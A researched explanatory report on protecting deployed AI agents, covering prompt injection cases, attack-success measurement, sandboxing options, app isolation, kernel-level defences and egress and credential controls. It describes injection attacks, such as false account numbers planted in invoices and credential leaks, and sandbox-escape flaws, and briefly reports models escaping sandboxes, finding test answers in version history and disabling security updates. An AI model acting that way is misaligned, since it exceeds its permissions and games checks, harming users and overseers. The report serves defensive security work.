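# Runtime isolation, privacy protection and behavioural control of deployed AI agents

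## How a deployed agent works and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads text, asks for a software tool to run, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. Companies use agents to write code, browse the web, sort mail and handle purchases. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry association of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that pursues a goal for its user using outside tools.

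An agent's mistakes can take effect directly, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's mistakes produce bad text that a person may or may not act on. Protecting agents therefore draws both on ordinary computer security, which limits what a program can reach, and on newer work that shapes what a model tends to do. The research is young. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found three papers on the subject from 2023, 42 from 2024, 121 from 2025 and 81 from 2026 up to late April.

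### The agent loop

Take an assistant with access to a mailbox, a file folder and a payment tool. Its user asks it to pay an invoice that arrived by email this morning. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described what happens next in OpenAI's coding agent, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, gave a general version. With the invoice filled in, it goes roughly like this:

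1. Instructions arrive. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts together a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The harness may retrieve content. Some agents look up background material in a database first, such as the company's payment policy, and add it to the prompt.
3. The model chooses a step. The harness turns the whole prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens in reply, often after some written reasoning. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "search the mailbox for this supplier".
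4. The tool runs. The model executes nothing itself. The harness passes the request to the mail program.
5. The result returns. The harness appends the text of the email to the prompt and queries the model again.

The loop then repeats. The assistant opens the attached PDF, looks in the folder for a matching purchase order, and calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. Finally it writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, and the loop stops.

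Bolin explained that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result is added to the prompt. The harness replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version only when it nears the limit of what the model can take in. A sentence from the email is therefore still in the prompt several steps later, when the model fills in the account number.

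### Why labels do not separate instructions from data

The context is everything the model receives at one step, and its parts deserve very different amounts of trust. Wang and colleagues treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data as in between. Conventional programs can give each kind of input its own channel, but an agent keeps them all in one memory, with separators between them.

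Developers label the parts. In OpenAI's interface, each item has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system first, then developer, user and assistant. But the model receives these labels as more tokens in the same sequence.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which prevent the engine from interpreting the submitted text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and nothing in that process separates data from instruction. He suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that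 outsiders can talk into using its privileges for them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

There is also direct evidence for this from inside the models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a piece of text. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they were run on an ordinary conversation about gardening, however, the role they detected depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on its label. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the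 correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text.

Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion measured lowest to 70% where it measured highest. This correlation could have other causes, but Ye and colleagues also tested style directly. When they reworded injected passages to keep the argument but drop the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

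A real boundary may still be possible. Researchers are working on models that treat some regions of the context as non-executable, and training can make a model much less likely to obey stray text. In the systems now in use, however, a separator only affects how likely the model is to obey such text and cannot prevent it from doing so.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in something the agent reads. Suppose the PDF invoice contains a sentence addressed to the assistant that gives a different bank account, and the user never notices it. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a password or access to the assistant. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it.

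Direct injection arrives through the user, who may not be malicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the coding agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had typed the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case.

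Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined it, reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) treats tricking a model directly as jailbreaking, a separate issue. The Frontier Model Forum and most of the surveys use the term in a wider sense that covers both.

Of the 247 papers that Ling and colleagues reviewed, 142 deal with prompt injection and 86 specifically with indirect prompt injection. Web pages are the most studied untrusted channel (55 papers), just ahead of tool results (54) and documents fetched by search (37). Ling and colleagues warn that these counts measure what researchers find interesting, and a neglected channel may be more dangerous than a well-studied one. For example, only 24 papers cover the poisoning of an agent's memory, yet if an agent keeps notes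 between sessions, an instruction that gets into them can reach the agent again weeks after the email that carried it is gone.

### What an attack can damage

Computer security traditionally distinguishes three properties that an attacker may violate. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and actions are what they should be, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, applies these properties to AI but replaces confidentiality with "privacy", according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policy.

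In the invoice assistant example, changing the account number is an attack on integrity. Planted text that makes the assistant forward other contracts from the folder is an attack on confidentiality. An attack on availability might keep the assistant busy with pointless tool calls until it hits a spending limit and the invoice goes unpaid. Security specialists call this a sponge attack.

Most research on attacks concerns integrity. Wang and colleagues classified 37 attack papers and found that 30 studied attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. The categories overlap in practice, since an attacker who wants data usually has to hijack the agent's actions to get it.

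### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by who or what starts the harmful action. External attackers are one category, and the other two are user misuse and model misbehaviour.

User misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. A careless user might run a destructive command without understanding it, or tell the agent to skip a check that has become annoying. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an example of malice, in which a company grants an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

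Model misbehaviour means that the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Improving the models does not by itself solve the problem, because better models misread situations less often but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The Australian guidance describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart.

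External attackers use prompt injection, and they also use conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

The invoice assistant could lose the same sum because its user told it to ignore a missing purchase order, because it paid twice after the supplier sent a reminder, or because the PDF carried a false account number. A filter for injected instructions helps only with the false account number. Restricting what the assistant can reach limits the loss whatever the cause, which is why so much engineering effort goes into reducing the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Anthropic gives the example of a password that never enters the agent's environment, so no user, model or attacker can leak it from there.

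### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some kinds of access are far more dangerous in combination. Willison named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

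The combination is easy to assemble by accident. A mailbox tool that can read and send has all three parts, since it holds private letters, accepts text from strangers and sends messages out. Information can also leave through less obvious channels, such as loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click. Willison's example of a single tool with all three parts was GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The server could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

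By mid-2025 Willison had collected dozens of reported cases in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. He was less hopeful about cases where users connect tools from different vendors, because no single vendor sees the whole combination.

The invoice assistant has all three capabilities, but the formula doesn't cover fraudulent payments, which require no data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap by widening the last item to any ability to "change state or communicate externally", which includes payments. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections. Followed strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from reading a stranger's invoice, consulting private files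 and paying in the same session without supervision. The Frontier Model Forum suggests partial versions for email agents, such as processing mail only from trusted senders or sending only to approved recipients, but admits that every such restriction makes the agent less useful.

### Who controls which layer

No single party can secure an agent because none controls all of it. The Frontier Model Forum divides an agent into the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness, and the tools, and spreads responsibility across five kinds of actor.

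| Party | What it controls | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and the weight the model gives to different instructions | How readily the model obeys a sentence in a PDF |
| Deployer | Isolation, permissions, monitoring and logs | Which folder the assistant can open |
| Tool or harness provider | The tools' functions and the loop that calls them | What the payment tool accepts |
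| Third parties | The sites and services the agent contacts | Whether the bank checks the agent's authority |
| User | The task and the access that goes with it | Whether the assistant gets the mailbox at all |

Protection supplied by one of these parties may not cover another's tools. Codex, for instance, applies its sandbox only to the command-line tool that comes with it. As Bolin noted, tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection. A user who sees the word "sandbox" in the settings could easily assume that it covers those tools too.

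Six national cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly wrote the Australian guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. Under the guidance, developers should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Vendors and operators should introduce agents in stages, starting with little access, and keep monitoring them. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

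One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's normal work, so nobody notices for some time.

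The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the invoice assistant should probably not be deployed. Industry practice already goes well beyond this advice. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and argues that the downside of not deploying agents grows as they improve. The agencies and Anthropic both accept that the model will sometimes fail, but they disagree about whether the limits around it are good enough yet.

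### Measuring attacks and defences

The basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate per scenario can be much higher than the rate per attempt, because attackers can try again. On one public benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone can raise a very low rate to a worrying level. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 9.5% for *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100.

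Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence, are a harder and more realistic test than fixed ones. Ye and colleagues, citing work from 2025, write that human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues report that 14 of the 37 attack papers they examined use automated search to find effective wording, while most defences are tested only against hand-written templates.

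Newer results look much better. In August 2026 Willison reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Anthropic models running in Anthropic's coding agent, in a test the company had commissioned. He wanted more independent confirmation. Even if the result is taken at face value, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence, and the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they were hardly independent.

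A success rate means little without a measure of utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence in place. An assistant that ignored the contents of every email would resist any instruction planted there, but it couldn't pay a bill whose amount and account number arrived by email. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly miss this problem because the user's prompt fully specifies their tasks, so a defence loses nothing by suppressing what the agent reads while working. They tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds, and none combined high trustworthiness and high utility with low delay.

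## Confining an agent's code: sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

One way to limit the damage an agent can do is to isolate the commands it runs from the rest of the machine. Most isolation relies on the fact that an ordinary program cannot open a file, start another program or send data over a network by itself. It has to send the kernel, the core of the operating system, a request called a system call. The kernel then carries out the operation or refuses. A sandbox either makes the kernel refuse more of these requests or puts another layer between the program and the kernel.

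### One file read under four kinds of isolation

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Something the agent reads misleads it, and it runs a command that opens a file of cloud passwords in the developer's home folder. The agent runs under the developer's account. Without isolation, the kernel checks only whether that account may read the file, so it returns the contents.

The lightest form of isolation uses features that the operating system already has. macOS has Seatbelt, which checks operations against a profile of rules. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap runs the agent's command with its own view of the file tree, in which some folders can be read-only or missing. Developers often add seccomp, which limits the types of system call a program may make. As Anthropic notes, every program that the command starts inherits the same limits, so the agent cannot avoid them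 by hiding one script inside another.

The password file may well still be readable. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, an unofficial guide to the open-source code of OpenAI's Codex, explains that on Linux the sandbox begins by mounting the entire file system read-only. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also allows reads by default. The command cannot change the file, and with the network switched off it cannot send the contents anywhere. But the contents can still enter the agent's context, and Anthropic notes that whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. Codex users can prevent this by marking particular files as unreadable.

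A sandbox of this type shares its kernel with the rest of the computer. The gVisor project, which makes an alternative, argues that a hostile program could therefore take over the machine with a single system call. A tight filter on system calls has to be written for one particular program, and some programs need such broad system calls that a safe filter is very hard or impossible to write. Filtering is especially difficult for agents, because nobody knows in advance which programs they will run.

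A container gives a program its own file tree, so the password file is absent unless someone has mounted the home folder into the container. But containers share the host's kernel, as Willison (2026) noted in recommending a guide to sandboxes by Luis Cardoso. Their protection depends heavily on the operator, who can easily mount too much or leave credentials inside.

gVisor puts a second kernel in between. The command's request goes to a program called the Sentry, which reimplements Linux from scratch in the language Go. When the Sentry needs a file from the host, it turns to a helper process called the Gofer. The operator's configuration lists the folders that the sandbox may use, and the home folder is not among them, so the read fails. The Sentry never passes the command's own system call through to the real kernel, and it can make only a narrow range of calls itself. To break out, an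 attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The price is compatibility, since a program cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor has not rebuilt.

A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, and the processor's hardware enforces the separation. Here the read goes to the guest kernel, whose own file system contains no password file. The only way out is through the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, and only certain events pass control to it. The gVisor project itself calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation. Each one, though, reserves part of the host's resources and has to boot a full kernel.

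The table adds Anthropic's ratings of strength and overhead for these options.

| Isolation | What handles the file read | What stays shared | Strength | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host kernel, with extra rules | Kernel, and often most readable files | Good | Very low |
| Container | The host kernel, with a separate file tree | Kernel, and any mounted folders | Depends on setup | Low |
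| gVisor | The Sentry, with help from the Gofer | A narrow part of the host kernel, and any mounted folders | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The guest kernel | Hypervisor, hardware, and any mounted folders | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine stops side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor. None of the four protects data that the operator deliberately placed inside it.

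### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses three of these methods in its own products, and it chose among them largely by who would be sitting at the keyboard.

The chat service claude.ai can write code for its users and run it on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last only for the session. The agent has no access to the user's own computer, so it can do little harm or useful work there. The main danger is that one customer's code will attack Anthropic's infrastructure or another customer's session, a risk hosting companies have long faced.

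Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and needs access to that machine's files, command line and network to be useful. At launch, it could read freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or connect to the network. Anthropic thought this would work because developers can read shell commands and already install untrusted software several times a week. Within weeks, however, users developed approval fatigue and paid less attention to each request. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which lets commands read files and write within the project folder but denies network access by default.

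Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal usage. This figure does not measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts could still improve safety indirectly, if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) run directly on the computer. Anthropic therefore says that the sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended work. For such work, it recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's "sandbox runtime", which applies the Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the entire process. A privileged process outside the sandbox also controls whether each command is sandboxed, so a persuasive injected prompt or a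 tired user's approval can get a command to run outside the sandbox.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, most of whom cannot read shell commands and so cannot judge whether to approve one, such as a command that finds and deletes every temporary file. Anthropic holds that a boundary should be absolute and always on when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. Cowork therefore uses a virtual machine, which can reach only two folders on the computer, a settings folder and the one the user picks for the agent to work in. Passwords stay in the computer's keychain. The user can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or in a mode that allows changes but no deletions.

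In the first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant exceptions. Whenever the machine failed to start, the whole product froze and the agent could not help with the error. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out local MCP servers, which it now treats like any other software that a user chooses to install. The company says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the agent's code can access. That seems right for the code, but some of the original design's appeal was that nothing outside the virtual machine acted on the model's output, which is no longer true.

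Willison has often complained that vendors document their sandboxes in too little detail for anyone to know how much to trust them, and he praised Anthropic's account as an exception.

### OpenAI's Codex sandbox

Codex resembles Claude Code more than Cowork. OpenAI's *Sandbox* separates two controls. The sandbox determines what a command is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Users choose among three sandbox modes:

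- Read-only mode lets Codex inspect files, but it needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- Workspace-write mode, the default for local work, lets it edit files and run routine commands within the project folder.
- Full-access mode, which OpenAI labels as dangerous, removes the limits on files and network.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists Seatbelt for macOS, bubblewrap with seccomp for Linux, and a separate sandbox for Windows, where Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run natively. Network access is off by default. Even inside a writable project, a few folders stay read-only, including the one where Git, the version-control program, keeps its records and settings.

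The cloud version of Codex runs in containers hosted by OpenAI. During setup, it has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

Running one sandbox inside another doesn't always work. A Docker container can block kernel features that the Codex sandbox needs, and in that case OpenAI suggests relying on the container and switching Codex's own sandbox off. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and says to switch the sandbox off only with trusted code. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, shown in *Running Codex safely*, is stricter and allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes.

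### Separating one application from another

All of these designs isolate the agent as a whole. The apps it uses still share one context, so text from one can influence how the model treats another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two invented ride-hailing apps. One app's description contained an instruction to add $10 to the other's fares. When a user asked for the cheapest ride, an ordinary assistant followed this instruction and reported the inflated price.

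IsolateGPT gives each app its own compartment, or "spoke", around a central "hub". It handles a request as follows:

1. The user's request goes to the hub, where a planning model selects the app to use and any others that might have to help.
2. The hub starts a spoke for that app. Each spoke is a separate process with its own instance of the language model and its own memory, and it receives the user's data only with permission.
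3. If the spoke needs another app, it sends the hub a request in a fixed format. Spokes cannot contact each other directly.
4. The hub compares the request with its original plan, adds a warning if the request was unexpected, and asks the user before passing it on. The answer returns by the same route.

Conventional code, with no language model in it, passes the messages between hub and spokes. Injected text therefore cannot talk it into anything.

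Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4 as the model. Of these, 20.2% succeeded against a comparison system without isolation. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and each request carried a warning. The actual success rate depends on how users respond. It could be as high as 7.6% if a user approved every request, which approval fatigue makes a realistic possibility.

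Isolation did not reduce the quality of the results in tests with one or several apps, and it added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of queries. It was somewhat less convenient for users, however. In one trial, an ordinary assistant booking a flight gave the airline app information about the user's heart surgery and asthma, which the user had mentioned earlier to a medical app. IsolateGPT asked for permission before sharing this information, and when the user refused, the booking stalled until the user typed in the details by hand.

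IsolateGPT does not protect an app from its own input. A malicious email can still take over the email app within its spoke, and the design only prevents the attack from spreading. In the invoice assistant, a mail app that requested other contracts from the file folder would trigger a warning. A false account number might not trigger one, because the user did ask the assistant to pass information from the mailbox to the payment tool. The user would have to spot the wrong number in the permission request.

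### Checking system calls against the user's request

An ordinary sandbox applies the same rules to every task, but whether an action is legitimate often depends on the task. Deleting a report, for example, is fine if the user asked for that but alarming if the user wanted a summary. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system that tries to take the task into account. ARGUS uses eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small, pre-checked programs to kernel events, and works with existing agents without changes to their code.

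ARGUS first records the user's request. It accepts only text from a channel such as the keyboard or the command line, so text from a web page cannot pass as the user's request. A language model then lists the files and internet hosts that the request names and what the user wants done with each. ARGUS discards any entry that the user's exact words do not support.

While the agent works, the kernel programs track every process it starts. File reads and changes inside the project folder go ahead at once. ARGUS pauses riskier operations, such as sending data over the network or altering files elsewhere, until it finds authorisation for them. It first looks for simple matches in the list, then a second language model judges the unclear cases. That model can allow an operation only if its stated confidence is at least 0.7.

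ARGUS would also allow the password file to be read, but it marks the process that reads it, and the mark spreads to every process and file that receives data from that process. Marked processes can send data freely only to destinations that the user named. If one tries to connect elsewhere and the second model objects, ARGUS kills that process but leaves the agent running. The agent gets an error, as if the command had failed, and can try another way to finish the task. After ten such interventions, ARGUS ends the session.

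Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark of 126 attack runs and 43 benign runs, in which agents executed real commands. They repeated each scenario five times per model and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. They judged success by traces of the attack itself, such as a particular file, and ignored ARGUS's own alerts.

| Model | Attack success without ARGUS | With ARGUS | Benign runs with a false alarm |
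|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Kashyap and colleagues report that ARGUS had a mean blocking rate of 74.1% across the four models, but this includes attacks that the model refused to carry out. With no defence, the rate was already about 45%. A fairer measure is the fall in attack success, which averaged 28.6 percentage points, from roughly 54% to 26%, so ARGUS stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is still far better than labelling untrusted text. On GPT-5.1, delimiters around tool output gave 2.7% protection, the same as no defence.

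The results were best when an attack needed conspicuous operations, such as running a strange command or sending out a password, and much worse when the attack resembled normal work. For attacks planted in web pages, local files and search results, the defence rate was between 20% and 47% for every model except Opus 4.7, which refused nearly all of them anyway.

Six scenarios tested attacks on ARGUS's own authorisation rules. The number of successful attacks stayed at three for GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, rose from two to three for Sonnet 4.6, and fell to zero only for Opus 4.7. Six scenarios are too few for firm conclusions, but the results give little reassurance that ARGUS would stop an attacker who has studied it. All attempts to shut ARGUS down failed.

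With ARGUS, agents' task completion fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, even though more than a quarter of GLM-5.2's benign runs set off an alarm. ARGUS runs only on Linux and cannot follow a task across several independent agents. It also assumes that the kernel is secure, so its guarantees do not cover attacks on the kernel itself. Nor do they cover attacks that use only permitted operations, such as writing something false into a file that the user asked the agent to edit.

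### Failures around the boundary

In Anthropic's experience, the well-known components (the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp) have held up. Most failures came from the newer software around them, which had not been hardened by years of attacks. For example, a network filter that Anthropic wrote itself let files out through an approved address.

Another weak point was the start of a session. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. But it used to read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands to run automatically. Someone who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code without agreeing to. Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by ignoring the project's settings until the user accepts. It advises other developers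 to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

Files can also carry an attack out of a sandbox. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* described seven flaws that the firm Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In the typical case, the agent writes a file in the project folder, as the sandbox allows. Later, a trusted program outside the sandbox, such as an editor extension or a version-control tool, reads the file and acts on it with the developer's full rights.

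Pillar traced the flaws to several common design mistakes. Some sandboxes relied on lists of forbidden files that could not keep up with the operating system, or treated project settings as harmless data when they worked as code. Others approved commands by name without checking the details, or left powerful background services within the agent's reach. Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them. Pillar disagreed because an attack only requires a developer to trust a poisoned project, an everyday risk with these tools. More broadly, Pillar concluded that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts.

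The read-only folders in Codex partly address this problem, and Anthropic's sandbox runtime similarly blocks changes to certain Git files and to scripts that run when a command line opens. The Linux version lists the blocked files only once, at launch, so it doesn't cover projects that the agent creates or downloads during the session. The Mac version checks each time a file is written, so it covers these projects too. Anthropic recommends that users check the writable folders after an unattended run.

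Strong isolation can also interfere with other defences. Many companies install security software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which appeared from outside as a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but it admits that this does not replace live monitoring. ARGUS would have the same problem if installed on the host, because the agent's system calls would go to the guest kernel.

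### Whether isolation is enough

The best argument for isolation is that it does not depend on the model's judgement. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, for example, a sandbox without access to the employee's cloud credentials would have prevented every leak.

Sceptics doubt that the boundary itself will hold. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* how AI models have got past sandboxes on their own, both in tests and in companies' internal systems. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the view that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain an agent with strong hacking skills, because "there is simply too much attack surface". Even display support gives such an agent more to exploit.

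This is a serious objection to calling every virtual machine a "gold standard". It matters most for agents that are both highly skilled at hacking and trying to escape. An ordinary virtual machine looks inadequate for a company testing such models, but it still gives substantial protection to an office worker whose assistant has read a malicious email. The objection is a stronger reason to build simpler virtual machines, with fewer features to attack, than to stop using them.

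Two other objections would apply even if no agent ever broke out of its sandbox. The first is that agents in separate sandboxes may still read the same material. Green, quoted by Willison, warns that email, Slack or shared documents could carry a malicious instruction from one agent to the next, like a computer worm. The second is that an agent may misuse access it is supposed to have. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of a gym's agent that had permission to call a booking service, with no limit on whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox can control whether an agent reaches the service, but somebody also has to define what the agent may do there.

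Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk, since an agent with network access can leak whatever it can read, and one with a writable project folder can damage the project. Isolation is therefore most useful for protecting whatever the agent does not need. The invoice assistant needs the mailbox and the payment tool, so it could still pay the wrong account even if it ran inside a flawless virtual machine.

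## Controlling network access and credentials

An agent that reads mail or pays bills needs network access, so its operator has to decide which outside services it may contact and how it will prove to them that it has permission. Limiting outgoing traffic is called egress control. The strict form blocks every connection except those to an allowlist of approved destinations.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, treats egress control as mandatory because an open connection lets an attacker send data out or operate the machine remotely. Egress control only works if the agent's file access is also limited. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted file access can easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

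### The path of an outgoing request

Suppose the invoice assistant runs in a sandbox and needs to ask a payment service whether a bill is still open. In the design that Anthropic recommends in its deployment guide, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) sits outside the sandbox and handles the request roughly like this:

1. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, so any attempt to contact another machine directly fails. The only way out is a local channel to the proxy.
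2. The assistant's code gives the proxy a request addressed to the payment service, with no password or key in it.
3. The proxy looks for the address on the allowlist. If the address is missing, the proxy refuses the request. Claude Code's proxy can also ask the user whether to allow a new address.
4. If the address is on the list, the proxy takes the payment service's key from its own store and adds it to the request.
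5. The proxy logs the request and forwards it, and the answer comes back through the same channel.

Most programs encrypt their traffic all the way to the service, so a simple proxy can see which site a program asked for but cannot read the request or add a credential. Anthropic's sandbox runtime works this way by default, and the company warns that code inside the sandbox could name an approved site and reach a different one. An operator can fix this with a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts each request, but the programs in the sandbox must first be set up to trust that proxy. Alternatively, a custom tool can pass the agent's request to a program outside the sandbox, which contacts the service itself. This avoids decryption but requires a tool for each service.

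Data can leak even before a connection opens. A computer normally sends a site's name to a name server to get its numerical address, and that request can itself carry data out. NVIDIA therefore recommends allowing these lookups only through designated, trusted servers.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar notes that a strict allowlist also prevents an agent from doing open-ended research and needs more maintenance with every new service. He suggests that companies start by only logging traffic, then add alerts for unusually large uploads and for connections to newly registered sites. These alerts are more practical than a strict allowlist, but they may arrive after the data has gone.

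As a compromise, NVIDIA recommends asking the user about unlisted destinations, but blocking any on a company-wide denylist even if the user approves them. It also recommends that software never remember an approval, since one legitimate exception could let a later attack through. This is sound advice against attackers, but it leads to more prompts and so more approval fatigue. A well-chosen allowlist reduces this fatigue because routine destinations don't need a prompt.

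### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

If the payment key is stored in a file inside the sandbox, any code running there can copy it, and the copy may work from anywhere until someone cancels the key. Storing the key only in the proxy prevents this. It also keeps the key out of the agent's context, and so out of the data sent to the model's provider.

The web version of Claude Code applies this idea to Git. Inside the sandbox, Git has a credential that identifies it to Anthropic's proxy. When the agent tries to upload changes, the proxy verifies this credential and checks that the changes are going to the branch (the line of development) set for the session. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the real access token and sends the request to GitHub. An attacker who took over the sandbox could still upload malicious code to that branch, but could not steal the user's GitHub token.

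Each key the proxy holds needs to be restricted to the service it belongs to. McKerchar warns that the agent still writes the request, including the address. If a general-purpose proxy adds the key to whatever it receives, a hijacked agent can address a request to an attacker's server, and the proxy will send the key there.

McKerchar's stricter option is the "sealed" tool. The agent picks a tool and fills in a few values, and a separate program builds the request from a fixed template, so the agent cannot change the address. He recommends this for a company's three to five most sensitive connections, such as payment systems, and accepts that the agent cannot improvise with them. He found no single project that offered the full design.

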